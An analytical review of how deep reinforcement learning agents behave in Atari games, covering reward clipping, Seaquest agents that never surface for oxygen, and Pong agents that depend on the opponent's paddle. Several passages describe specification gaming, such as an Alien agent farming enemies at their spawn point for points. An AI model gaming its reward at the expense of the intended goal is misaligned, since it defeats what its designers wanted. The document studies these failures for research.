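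Clipping made the box count the same as a single brick, which explains why it added so little but not why the value was lower than in other states. The states with the box may have differed in some other way, such as having fewer bricks left nearby. Showing the network the same screens with the box erased would separate the box's effect from that of any other differences.

The agent did collect the bonus bricks, in a fixed order that began at the bottom left. Clipping reduces their reward to that of an ordinary brick too, but a DQN can still learn to value them because they make the ghosts temporarily vulnerable and unable to kill the agent.

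### The mother-ship and the spawn point

Chrabaszcz and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train agents on unclipped scores, and the agents went after large rewards, "sometimes even at the cost of the main game objective". In Space Invaders, the best agent hit every mother-ship that crossed the top of the screen. In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible, went to the place where enemies appear and killed each new one for points, but it could not tell when its invincibility ended.

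The Alien strategy is a score loop that lasts as long as the invincibility does. The three evolved agents averaged between 4,581 and 5,879 points, compared with 3,748 for the clipped Double DQN. Unclipped rewards alone probably don't account for the difference, because Double DQN with Pop-Art scored only 3,214. The evolution strategy also differs in other ways, including its lack of discounting. In Space Invaders, hitting every mother-ship brought no advantage over Double DQN. The best evolved agent averaged 2,186, compared with 2,526 for Double DQN with clipping and 2,590 with Pop-Art.

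Clipping removes some distortions and creates others because it makes an agent undervalue anything that brings a few large rewards, whether a detour, such as the mother-ship in Space Invaders, or a central part of the game, such as rescuing divers in Seaquest. An agent trained without clipping still may not play as intended, because it pursues the points as the designers assigned them, and designers sometimes gave many points to things that don't advance the game.

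### What later agents use instead

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) applied the method to the harder problem of training a single network to play all 57 games. It used IMPALA, a policy-gradient agent that also estimates returns. With Pop-Art, IMPALA's median score was 110% of the human level with clipping and 101% without. Without Pop-Art, IMPALA scored about 60% with clipping and close to 0% without, so rescaling made up for most of what the network lost when clipping was removed.

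Most large value-based agents went a different way, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They learn a compressed version of each Q-value, usually with the function

h(x) = sgn(x) (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x,

where sgn(x) is the sign of x. To calculate a target, the agent converts its estimate for the next situation back into points, discounts it, adds the reward and compresses the result. One agent that does this is Agent57 (2020), DeepMind's successor to R2D2 and the first agent to beat the human reference score on all 57 games.

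Hester and colleagues used a logarithm to compress each reward, which is quite different from compressing the return. If we ignore discounting, the three methods give the ghosts and pellets the following values.

| Method | Four ghosts | 300 pellets |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping each reward | 4 | 300 |
| Taking the logarithm of each reward | 25 | 719 |
| Compressing the return | 57 | 57 |

Only the last method treats the two as equal, as the game's score does. It can still distort choices when the outcome is uncertain, because the network learns an average of compressed values. An even chance of 1,600 points or nothing is worth 800 on average, but the average of the compressed values corresponds to a guaranteed reward of only about 435. An agent trained this way may therefore be too cautious about chasing a ghost that might get away.

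*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) presents MEME, an agent built from Agent57 that also compresses its Q-values. The paper's table of settings has x² in place of |x| in the compression formula, very probably by mistake, since x² would leave large values almost unchanged by the compression. MEME trains 16 policies together, with different discount factors and exploration bonuses. It divides each policy's prediction errors by their standard deviation to keep the policies with the largest Q-values from dominating the shared network. In tests on eight games, this division helped overall, but less than most of the other changes.

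The longer horizon is the more important change for cases like Time Pilot. MEME's discount factors range from 0.97 to 0.9997, which by the customary measure gives horizons of 2.2 seconds to 3.7 minutes. An agent with the longest horizon can account for what happens well after it reaches the next level. MEME also doesn't end training episodes when the agent loses a life. It beat the human reference score on every game within 390 million frames, while Agent57 needed 78 billion. But MEME differs from DQN in so many other ways that these results don't measure the effect of dropping clipping.

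Clipping remains hard to beat for high scores. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) proposed a method much like MEME's division of errors, but found that clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives. It attributes this to the design of many Atari games, which happens to suit agents that collect many rewards regardless of size. Delfosse and colleagues still clipped rewards for some of their PPO agents in 2024.

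## Seaquest: agents that do not surface for oxygen

In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen. Some trained agents shoot enemies well but never surface, so they lose a life when the oxygen runs out even if they avoid every collision. Value-based, policy-gradient and evolved agents have all failed this way. Reward clipping, which leads agents to neglect the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, can't fully explain the failure, because an agent that lives longer also collects more clipped rewards.

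### Two steps that earn nothing

An oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen shrinks while the submarine is under water. Surfacing refills it if there is a diver on board, but the player loses a life if there isn't. According to Zahavy and colleagues, each enemy is worth 20 points and each diver 50 at the start of the game, but the player gets the points for divers only by surfacing with six of them. Surfacing with one to five refills the oxygen but earns no points.

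Surfacing with six divers initially earns 300 points, as much as shooting 15 enemies, plus a bonus for the remaining oxygen. Each such rescue also raises the value of every later enemy by 10 points, to a maximum of 90, and of every later diver by 50, to a maximum of 1,000. After seven rescues, each enemy is worth four and a half times as much as at the start. After 19, bringing up six divers earns 6,000 points.

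To get more than one tank of air per life, an agent has to pick up a diver and then surface. A diver adds no air until the submarine surfaces, and surfacing without a diver is fatal. Shooting an enemy, by contrast, earns points immediately.

### What the agents did

Zahavy and colleagues' DQN learned part of this. With a diver on board, it usually kept shooting until the oxygen was nearly gone and then surfaced to refill the tank, though it sometimes surfaced earlier. Without a diver, it rose towards the surface as the oxygen ran down and kept shooting there. It had learned not to surface completely, but it didn't look for a diver. It never had more than two divers on board and never explored the bottom of the sea. In one recorded scene, it shot at a diver as if the diver were an enemy.

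DQN scores about 5,000 points in Seaquest, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. An agent that never brings up six divers gets 20 points per enemy, so it needs 250 hits to reach 5,000. It probably can't reach that score without refilling its oxygen several times.

Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, trained an A3C agent for at least 40 million frames, and it never learned to surface. In 100 test games it averaged 1,749 points, with a reported variance of 11.44. That figure must be the standard deviation, because every score without a rescue is a multiple of 20, and multiples of 20 that average 1,749 have a variance of at least 9 × 11 = 99. A standard deviation of 11.44 means that most games ended after 87 or 88 hits. One would expect such uniform scores from an agent that shoots at a steady rate until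 its air runs out.

Two value-based agents had trouble surfacing for oxygen. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) describes a dueling double DQN that stayed within a narrow range of depths, shot left and right at whatever came along and never learned to surface. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019), a double DQN trained for two million steps died mostly from suffocation rather than collisions.

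Most of the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and soon ran out of oxygen. The best run of their simple evolution strategy may be an exception. It averaged 2,849.7 points over 30 test games, for a total of 85,490, which is not a multiple of 20. By the rules above, that is possible only if the agent brought up six divers at least once. The totals of the other five runs are all multiples of 20.

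| Agent | Learner | How it dealt with oxygen | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (Zahavy and colleagues) | Value-based | Surfaced if it had a diver | about 5,000 |
| A3C (Weitkamp and colleagues) | Policy-gradient | Never surfaced | 1,749 |
| Simple evolution strategy, three runs (Chrabaszcz and colleagues) | Evolution strategy | Mostly suffocated at the bottom | 2,850, 1,203 and 947 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy, three runs (Chrabaszcz and colleagues) | Evolution strategy | Mostly suffocated at the bottom | 1,424, 1,040 and 960 |
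| Split-attention agent (Rosynski and colleagues) | Value-based, with a memory of earlier frames | Collected six divers and surfaced | 9,521 |

The last agent in the table shows that value-based learning can produce an agent that surfaces for oxygen. Rosynski and colleagues trained it for about 13 million steps. It differs from their dueling double DQN in several ways, including its memory, and they did not test which of these explains the result.

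### Whether the network responds to the oxygen bar

An agent might run out of oxygen because its network does not detect the oxygen bar, or because it detects the bar but has not learned to surface when the bar is low. Two of the studies seem to disagree about which explanation is correct.

Weitkamp and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find which parts of the image supported each move in the last frames before their agent suffocated. They saw no direct response to the oxygen bar and suggested that the agent might never have connected the shrinking bar with the end of the episode.

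Rosynski and colleagues found that Grad-CAM doesn't highlight the oxygen bar or the collected divers in Seaquest. They also used guided backpropagation, which traces a network's output back to individual pixels and keeps only the positive signals on the way. This method showed that the dueling double DQN responded to the oxygen bar, although the agent never surfaced. Their split-attention agent also responded to the bar, and it surfaced when the bar was empty.

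Grad-CAM probably misses the bar because of an averaging step. A network's image-processing layers produce a set of feature maps, each showing where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight,

α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A_k,

where y is the score of the chosen action, A_k is the value at one position in map k, and the sum runs over all Z positions. It then adds up the maps in proportion to their weights. Suppose a map has 100 positions and the action's score depends on only one of them, with a gradient of 1. The map's weight is then 0.01. Another map with a gradient of just 0.1 everywhere gets a weight of 0.1, ten times as much. A small object in a fixed place, like the oxygen bar, can therefore matter a great deal and barely show up.

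Weitkamp and colleagues also examined only their A3C agent's actor, which chooses the moves, and not its critic, which estimates the return. If an agent had learned to predict death when the oxygen bar is empty, but not how to avoid it, its critic would respond to the bar. Its actor would not need to, because it would make the same moves whatever the oxygen level.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues had found that with image classifiers, guided backpropagation works much like an edge detector, highlighting sharp outlines whatever the network has learned. An oxygen bar has very sharp outlines, so it might be highlighted even if the agent had learned nothing about it. Rosynski and colleagues write that Adebayo's finding does not seem to apply to reinforcement learning agents. In their results, fish at the submarine's usual depth stood out much more than fish elsewhere, which an edge detector could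 not explain. This supports their view, although they use the observation only to argue that the agent avoids parts of the sea.

Zahavy and colleagues provide better evidence, using a method that does not depend on highlighting pixels. They found that their DQN's value estimates rose and fell with the remaining oxygen, so this network did encode the oxygen level.

The question remains open for A3C. Rosynski and colleagues trained an A3C agent that also stayed at one depth. Guided backpropagation on its critic showed almost no response outside that depth range, which does not include the oxygen bar. However, they do not mention the bar when describing this agent, and it may affect the critic only when nearly empty. Weitkamp and colleagues may still have been right about their agent, although Grad-CAM could not establish this.

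### Predicting death without preventing it

The design of a dueling network makes it easy to see how an agent can register the danger and do nothing. The network calculates its Q-values in two parts:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all actions)

The agent's Q-values combine V(s), the value stream's estimate of how good the situation is, with A(s, a), the advantage stream's estimate of how much better or worse each action is than the others. In Rosynski and colleagues' agent, the value stream responded more strongly to the oxygen bar. As the air runs out, V(s) can correctly fall, but this lowers the Q-values of all 18 joystick actions by the same amount. The drop doesn't change which action has the highest Q-value, so the submarine keeps shooting.

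In another example, two programming errors in an early version of Rosynski and colleagues' split-attention network left its value stream producing strong but chaotic signals, and only the advantage stream learned. The agent still scored more than 3,000 points, and the researchers would not have noticed the errors from its score.

Rupprecht and colleagues trained a second network to produce realistic game screens and searched for screens on which the agent assigned a high Q-value to a particular action. Many of the Seaquest screens they found showed little or no oxygen left. If the agent had understood the danger, these screens should have appeared mainly in searches for moving up, but they appeared for every action. The agent may not even have predicted its death in time, since low oxygen evidently did not rule out high Q-values.

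They also searched for screens on which an agent trained with ACKTR, a policy-gradient method, rated some actions very good and others very bad. Several of these screens showed low oxygen, which suggests the agent had learned that its next move mattered when oxygen was low.

### How far ahead the agent has to look

Agents may fail to surface because the benefit comes too late to affect their choices. With γ = 0.99, a reward half a minute away has about 1% of its full weight, so an agent with a full tank has almost no incentive to plan for oxygen. But it doesn't have to decide until the tank is nearly empty, when the benefit is closer.

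Suppose an agent shoots enemies at a steady rate, and call the return from doing this forever G. If its air runs out after t decisions and the lost life ends the training episode, its return is only G(1 − γ^t). Suppose it can instead spend d decisions fetching a diver and surfacing, earns nothing on the way, and never needs air again. The return from the trip is γ^d G. The agent can put the trip off until only d decisions of air are left, and at that moment going is better than staying if

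γ^d > 1 − γ^d, or γ^d > 1/2.

With γ = 0.99, this holds only if the trip takes fewer than 69 decisions, or 4.6 seconds. The limit doesn't depend on how long a full tank lasts or how fast the agent shoots enemies. It is too high, because in the real game the submarine soon needs air again. But the agent can also shoot on the way. If it shoots enemies at a fraction f of its normal rate during the trip, the condition becomes γ^d > (1 − f) / (2 − f).

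| Shooting on the way | Longest worthwhile trip, γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Half the normal rate | 1.4 seconds | 7.3 seconds | 244 seconds |
| Three quarters of the normal rate | 2.1 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 358 seconds |

A submarine that already has a diver on board only needs to go up, which presumably takes a few seconds at most. A DQN with accurate Q-values and γ = 0.99 should surface in that case, and Zahavy and colleagues' agent did. If the submarine has to find a diver first, surfacing can take much longer, especially when none is on the screen. Rupprecht and colleagues used γ = 0.95, so at the usual 15 decisions per second their agent had little incentive to surface even with a diver on board.

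The same calculation explains why a DQN doesn't pick up divers in advance. With 20 seconds of air left, having a diver can add at most 0.99^300 × G, or about 5% of G. A detour of more than five decisions (a third of a second) without points would reduce the return by more than that. Zahavy and colleagues found that neither a diver on the screen nor one on board raised their agent's value estimates. They conclude that the agent doesn't understand divers, but with plenty of air left, accurate Q-values would hardly have risen either.

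Whether training episodes end at a lost life also matters in Seaquest. If the episode continues, the submarine restarts with a full tank, so suffocating refills the tank after a short interruption. Running out of lives is usually too far in the future to affect the agent's choices. This fits the result of Roderick and colleagues, whose Seaquest agent did much better when training episodes ended at a lost life.

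A short horizon therefore makes the failure more likely, but agents can also fail without one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' evolution strategy ranks agents by their undiscounted scores over whole games, and most of its agents still ran out of oxygen.

### What clipping hides

Zahavy and colleagues give reward clipping as another reason for DQN's low score. Without clipping, the first rescue of six divers is worth as much as 15 enemies. With clipping, the rescue earns at most 1 for each step on which the score rises. Clipping also removes the most important long-term benefit, the rise in points per enemy, because an enemy worth 90 points brings the same reward of 1 as an enemy worth 20.

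Reward clipping could explain why an agent that has learned to refill its tank never tries to collect six divers, but it doesn't explain why agents suffocate. Refilling with a single diver earns no points with or without clipping. Surviving lets the agent shoot more enemies, and clipping leaves that reward intact. The evolved agents trained on unclipped scores and still mostly stayed at the bottom.

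### Learning to avoid the surface

Exploration is a more promising explanation, because what an agent learns early in training can keep it from learning more. An agent that moves at random will sometimes surface without a diver and lose a life, so it can quickly learn that the surface is dangerous. To discover that surfacing with a diver is safe, it must do so by chance, which becomes rare once it avoids the surface. Rosynski and colleagues make the same point about their dueling double DQN, which had learned to stay within its usual range of depths and so could not learn to surface.

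Zahavy and colleagues' agent had only partly got past this stage. The map of its game states has separate clusters for states with a diver on board, so the network could detect the few pixels that show one. The agent also behaved differently in those states, so its remaining mistakes are unlikely to come from failing to detect the diver.

If too little exploration is the problem, an agent that repeats each action for longer should do better. About a third of the 18 joystick actions move the submarine up and a third move it down, so random moves mostly cancel out. Suppose the submarine needs two seconds of steady climbing to reach the surface, which is 30 decisions at the usual frame skip of four. Random moves typically need about 30² / (2/3) = 1,350 decisions, or 90 seconds, to cover that distance. If each action lasts 20 frames, the steady climb takes six decisions, and random moves need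 about 6² / (2/3) = 54 decisions, or 18 seconds.

Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran (2016) tested this idea in *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network*. They doubled the number of outputs of a DQN so that the agent could choose to repeat each joystick action for either four or 20 frames. One of their reasons was that a submarine deep under water and low on oxygen should keep going up. They gave all the networks in their comparison final hidden layers of the same size.

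| Frames per action | Seaquest score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5,450 |
| 20 | 1,707 |
| 4 or 20, as the agent chooses | 10,458 |

The agent that could choose the length of its moves made 70% of them long. The agent restricted to long moves scored about as badly as the A3C agent that never surfaced, probably because long moves kept it from dodging enemies in time.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do not report how often any of these agents surfaced, but their figures suggest that the agent with a choice did. It completed 17 games in 10,000 decisions. Its mixture of long and short moves averaged about 15 frames per decision, so a game lasted about two and a half minutes. To score 10,458 points in that time from enemies worth 20 points each, it would have needed three and a half hits per second, which is hard to believe. If those games were typical, the agent must have been rescuing divers, which requires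 surfacing.

This result supports the exploration explanation but does not prove it, because longer moves also change how far ahead the agent looks. If the discount applies per decision, 100 decisions cover about 25 seconds instead of 6.7. For the agent restricted to 20-frame moves, they cover 33 seconds, yet that agent did worst of all, so looking further ahead is not enough by itself.

An experiment with evolved networks avoids this difficulty. According to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, Alexander Braylan and others found that their evolved agents played Seaquest best when each action lasted 180 frames. That is three seconds, long enough for a single choice to take the submarine to the surface. Since evolution doesn't discount future rewards, the improvement in those agents cannot come from a longer discounting horizon.

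For their A3C agent, Weitkamp and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, fine-grained action repetition, which Sahil Sharma and others proposed in 2017. As Weitkamp and colleagues describe it, the agent repeats a randomly chosen action, and the number of repeats declines over time. They did not try it on Seaquest.

Another approach rewards variety directly. Chrabaszcz and colleagues point to work by Edoardo Conti and others, who added novelty search to an evolution strategy. The method trains several networks side by side and favours those that behave differently from earlier ones as well as those that score highly. An agent that surfaced would then get credit for doing something new before it had learned to gain points by surfacing. Chrabaszcz and colleagues see this as a way out of local optima like the one in Seaquest. Their own results also depended heavily on luck, since with the same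 settings the average score of their best run was three times that of their worst.

In Name This Game, another underwater game, the player gets air from a pipe. On screens where the player was close to the pipe, Rupprecht and colleagues' double DQN gave some actions much higher Q-values than others. The same method therefore learned that air matters in a game where getting it does not require a diver. The two games differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a hint.

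### Forgetting rare disasters

In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) propose that DQNs repeat fatal mistakes because they forget them. As an agent gets better at avoiding a disaster, fewer examples of it remain in the replay memory. The network then stops training on them, its Q-values for the dangerous situations drift, and the agent makes the mistake again. Lipton and colleagues show this in a simple task where a player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it goes over the edge. The DQN quickly learns a nearly perfect policy, then keeps switching between that policy and walking off the edge.

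Their remedy is a second network that estimates the probability F(s) that a situation will lead to disaster within a set number of steps. Training subtracts a penalty from the usual target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

λ sets the size of the penalty. The second network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe situations, drawn from separate memories, so half of its training examples are dangerous even when the agent rarely encounters such situations.

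In Seaquest, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a disaster. With the penalty, the agent lost lives about as often as without it but scored significantly more. It lost fewer lives at first, but later lost more and earned more points. The count does not separate suffocation from collisions, so it does not show whether the agent got better at surfacing.

Forgetting about suffocation is an unlikely explanation for agents that never surface, because they suffocate often. If each life lasts 40 seconds, or 600 decisions, a memory of one million steps contains more than 1,600 deaths. Successful trips to the surface are rare for such an agent. Forgetting could therefore work in the opposite direction from the one Lipton and colleagues describe, with the few lucky refills disappearing from memory before the network has learned from them.

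Their settings also made the penalty unlikely to help with oxygen. In Seaquest, the second network learned to recognize situations within five steps of a lost life. At 15 decisions per second, five steps last a third of a second, which is usually too short to reach the surface. They had noticed the same problem in another task, balancing a pole on a cart, where a warning five moves ahead came too late for the agent to correct its course.

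### Forcing the submarine to surface

Researchers can also make an agent surface without waiting for it to learn. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, added a program called a shield, which checks each action the agent chooses and replaces any that would lead to breaking a rule. To make the shield act early enough, software uses the rules and a simplified model of the game to work out in advance every situation in which the agent can still obey the rules. The shield then blocks any action that would take the agent outside those situations. A submarine at the bottom therefore has to start rising with more air left than one near the surface.

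For Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues used a shield to enforce two rules on a DQN agent. The submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface without a diver while it still has enough oxygen. The shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers from the emulator. The agent never broke either rule, but it scored no better than it did without the shield.

This result is surprising if failing to surface is the main problem. The likely reason is that the rules force the agent to surface but not to pick up a diver first. If air is running out and no diver is on board, the shield sends the submarine up, and the agent loses a life at the surface despite obeying both rules. Counting the divers on board at each forced ascent would show how often this happened. Without those counts, it is also possible that the DQN already surfaced often enough by itself for the shield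 to make little difference.

A rule that also required picking up a diver would be harder to enforce, because the agent can't pick one up until one appears. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) uses rules that can express such goals. Each rule combines assumptions about how the game behaves with guarantees about what the agent will do, which can include a goal the agent must be able to achieve repeatedly. The shield blocks any action that would put that goal permanently out of reach.

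Their method also handles mistaken assumptions. If the game does something the assumptions exclude, the method weakens them just enough to allow it, weakens the guarantees too if necessary, and then computes a new shield. Georgescu and colleagues tested the method on Seaquest and on a controller for a mine's water pump. They report that agents with the adaptive shield followed the rules perfectly and earned close to the highest possible reward. The shield only keeps a goal achievable, so the agent still has to learn to pursue it. In the oxygen problem, the shield could preserve the chance to pick up a diver, but it wouldn't make the agent do so.

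### Later agents

Agent57 and MEME beat the human reference score in every game of the usual test set, including Seaquest. An agent that never surfaced for oxygen could hardly score that high in Seaquest, so both presumably learned to surface. Since both are value-based, neither the game nor learning from Q-values makes failure to surface unavoidable.

Their success doesn't show which explanation is correct for the earlier agents, because both differ from DQN in exploration, clipping and discounting at once. With MEME's highest discount factor, 0.9997, even a trip of two and a half minutes without points is worthwhile by the calculation above. To separate the causes, researchers could start with an ordinary DQN that suffocates, change one of these settings at a time, and count how often the agent picks up a diver and how often it surfaces with one. A longer horizon alone should make the agent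 pick up more divers while it still has plenty of air. If it still never surfaced, researchers could test better exploration next.

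## Pong: depending on the opponent's paddle

Pong agents react to the computer opponent's paddle, which they could ignore. They win nearly every point while that paddle follows the ball, but most of them lose badly once it stops. This happens with both value-based and policy-gradient agents. Reward clipping can't be the cause, because it leaves Pong's rewards unchanged. Many Seaquest agents have the opposite problem and fail to react to an oxygen bar that they need.

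### What the opponent's paddle gives away

In Pong, a simplified form of table tennis, each player slides a paddle up and down one side of the screen to hit a ball back. The first to 21 points wins. The agent controls the right paddle, and the game controls the left. The agent's reward is 1 when it wins a point and −1 when it loses one, so its score for a game is the point margin, from −21 to 21.

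Blüml and colleagues explain that the opponent follows a fixed rule, moving its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. An agent can therefore tell roughly how high the ball is from the opponent's paddle alone, and can return many shots by keeping its own paddle level with the opponent's.

The opponent's paddle sometimes falls behind the ball, which is how it can be scored against. This should happen mainly when a fast shot is heading toward the opponent, and the agent has nothing to hit then. When the ball is heading toward the agent, the opponent has just hit it and its paddle is still close to the ball's height, so the paddle is a good guide to that height when the agent most needs one.

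Training doesn't push a DQN to rely on the ball rather than the opponent's paddle. It reduces the error in the Q-values only for situations the agent has encountered. If the ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height in those situations, the network can predict the return about equally well from either one. The paddle is also larger than the ball, so it probably stands out better in an image shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

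*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes an early sign of this problem in a purpose-built copy of Pong. The researchers trained a small network against an opponent that always tracked the ball, then tested it against a person and against an opponent that tracked the ball only while it was approaching. The network did no better than random moves against either. The researchers suspected that it had been using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was. The network learned from batches of ten whole games, which is typical of policy-gradient methods rather than DQN.

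### Holding the opponent still

Delfosse and colleagues found the same dependence in the Atari game in 2024. They describe it as previously unknown, although the 2021 experiment had pointed to it. They used the same kinds of PPO agent as in Kangaroo and checked which objects influenced each move using the object-based agents' decision trees.

The agents were tested on two altered versions of Pong. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible, and an agent trained from images failed even to catch the ball. In the other, called Lazy Enemy, the opponent stays still after returning the ball until the agent hits it.

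*HackAtari* describes how the second version works by overwriting values in the console's memory. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places there. Changing one has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step, but changing the other moves the paddle. The software compares the ball's current and previous positions to determine the ball's direction. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the software resets the opponent's paddle to the height at which it hit the ball.

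PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong for ten million frames dropped from an average score of 16.0 to −12.6 in this version. Blüml and colleagues later repeated the test with six kinds of agent, trained for 200 million frames. Three are variants of DQN. C51 predicts a range of possible returns instead of an average, M-DQN changes the reward to keep the policy more varied, and i-DQN trains a chain of Q-value estimates, where each supplies the targets for the next.

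To compare games with different scoring, they measured the change in each agent's lead over random moves:

c = ((a′ − r′) − (a − r)) / |a − r|

Here a and a′ are the agent's scores in the ordinary and altered games, and r and r′ are the scores of random moves. Random moves score about −20.7 in ordinary Pong and −20.1 against the lazy opponent. DQN's score dropped from 19 to −15, which gives (5.1 − 39.7) / 39.7, or a loss of 87%.

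| Agent | Learner | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Loss of lead over random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Value-based | 19 | −15 | 87% |
| M-DQN | Value-based | 20 | −16 | 90% |
| i-DQN | Value-based | 19 | −18 | 95% |
| C51 | Value-based | 5 | −13 | 72% |
| PPO | Policy-gradient | 18 | −15 | 87% |
| IMPALA | Policy-gradient | 9 | 6 | 12% |

DQN's score of −15 means it lost by about 21 points to 6. PPO did just as badly, so learning Q-values does not explain the vulnerability. IMPALA was the only agent that still won, though it had been one of the weaker agents in the ordinary game.

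### What else could explain the drop

*HackAtari* checks whether the altered game is simply harder. PPO agents trained against the lazy opponent from the beginning averaged 18.1, slightly more than agents trained on ordinary Pong scored in that game, so the altered game is at least as easy to learn.

The comparison with human players is weaker evidence. People averaged −13.7 in the ordinary game and −12.2 in the altered one, which suggests that the change did not hurt their play. But each average may come from as few as three players, and they lost heavily in both versions. Even after its score fell sharply, the PPO agent played about as well as they did.

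An agent that copies the height of the opponent's paddle should lose only part of its skill in this test, because it would be level with where the opponent hit the ball and would still return fairly flat shots. This fits the scores of most agents, which were well below their usual level but better than those from random moves.

A lazy opponent changes the play as well as the cue. When the agent hits the ball, the opponent is no longer level with it, so a shot that always beat the usual opponent may stop working. Rallies then last longer, and an agent used to short ones has more chances to miss. Hiding the opponent avoids this problem because the invisible paddle plays exactly as before. However, training included no screens with only one paddle, and a network may fail on any unfamiliar image. The lazy opponent adds no new shapes or colours, although the combination of paddle and ball positions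 is still unusual.

The object-based agents provide better evidence because they receive coordinates, so unfamiliar images don't affect them. Delfosse and colleagues corrected the problem by retraining these agents without the distance to the opponent's paddle. The ball is therefore enough to learn the game from, but agents given the opponent's position came to depend on it.

An agent may depend on the opponent's paddle without favoring it over the ball, since it may use both and play badly when either one is misleading. To find out how much the agent relies on each, researchers could run the reverse test, shifting the ball in the agent's input while the opponent's paddle stays correct. The maps that mark important parts of the screen do not show this. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the agents appear to be following the whole game sensibly.

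### One shot, repeated 21 times

Another Pong agent won even though it did not follow the ball most of the time. Weitkamp and colleagues trained an A3C agent, a policy-gradient learner, for at least 40 million frames. It won all 100 of its test games 21–0, with only one hit per point. The first point of each game could vary, but after that the agent always hit the ball high, so it bounced off the wall and travelled all the way down the opponent's side. The agent then retreated to the lower right corner.

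An agent trained for only 500,000 frames played differently. It kept tracking the ball and won by about 15 points on average.

The shot presumably works because the opponent reacts to where the ball is, not to where it will be after the bounce. Once the agent had found a shot that exploits this, it didn't need to learn anything else about the opponent. If the agent is in the same place whenever a new ball comes into play, the same shot will work again, which may be why it always returns to the corner.

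Discounting favors such a shot over a long rally, even if both always win the point. With γ = 0.99, winning a point every two seconds forever has a return of about 2.8, while winning one every six seconds has a return of only about 0.7. The quick shot also earns the highest possible score, so the agent has not failed to learn, and discounting has not led it to a worse result.

The 100 perfect games may be nearly the same game played 100 times, because Weitkamp and colleagues used a version of Pong without added randomness and the agent always chose the action it rated highest. The less trained agent's scores also barely varied, with an average of 14.99 and a reported variance of 0.09. Even if that figure is a true variance and not a standard deviation, as it was for their Seaquest agent, at least 91 of its 100 games must have ended with the same 15-point margin. That agent did not use the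 repeated shot, so its uniform scores probably come from the emulator's lack of randomness.

### What sticky actions change

Machado and colleagues attribute the ALE's determinism to the console, which had no built-in source of randomness. Their remedy, sticky actions, gives each frame a 25% chance of repeating the previous action.

At the usual frame skip of four, a change of action takes effect immediately in 75% of cases and one frame late in about 19%. In one case in 256, it never takes effect, because the agent's next decision comes first. If the winning shot took five changes of action, all five would take effect on time in 0.75^5, or 24%, of attempts. The chance of every change taking effect on time for all 21 points would be 0.75^105, or about one in 13 trillion.

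An agent that watches the ball and corrects for the delays can still win without repeating its moves exactly. This is why sticky actions hurt the Brute, which only replays moves, far more than a DQN. *Dopamine* reports that sticky actions usually lower the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, although Rainbow scored higher with them in Space Invaders and remained better than DQN overall. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that sticky actions do not hurt learners with more robust policies, such as DQN.

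Testing Weitkamp and colleagues' agent with sticky actions would show whether it adjusts its shot to the ball or only repeats a sequence of moves. Sticky actions would not stop an agent from relying on the opponent's paddle, because the opponent follows the ball just as closely when the agent's moves are delayed. Blüml and colleagues used sticky actions in all their tests. Four of their six agents still scored between 18 and 20 in ordinary Pong, but all four scored far lower against the lazy opponent.

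### Making other games easier

Blüml and colleagues extended the test to 17 games, with 32 alterations in total. They chose mainly alterations that make a game easier or change only its appearance, because earlier studies had mostly made games harder after training, and it is hard to infer what an agent has learned from a lower score on a harder game.

People recruited online played 15 of the games, with one alteration each, as a check that the alterations had not made the games harder. Each participant practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Scores rose in 13 games. They dropped slightly in Bank Heist, where the alteration adds police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

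The participants always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. Having a second group play the ordinary game twice would show how much. Practice is less of a concern for some alterations. For example, stopping all the cars should not make it harder to cross a road.

The agents did much worse. IMPALA lost more than half of its lead over random play in 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents trained from images generally lost even more. The scores below are averages of the middle half of each agent's games, so a few extreme results don't dominate.

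| Game | Alteration | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout | All bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders | Shields are one pixel further right | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
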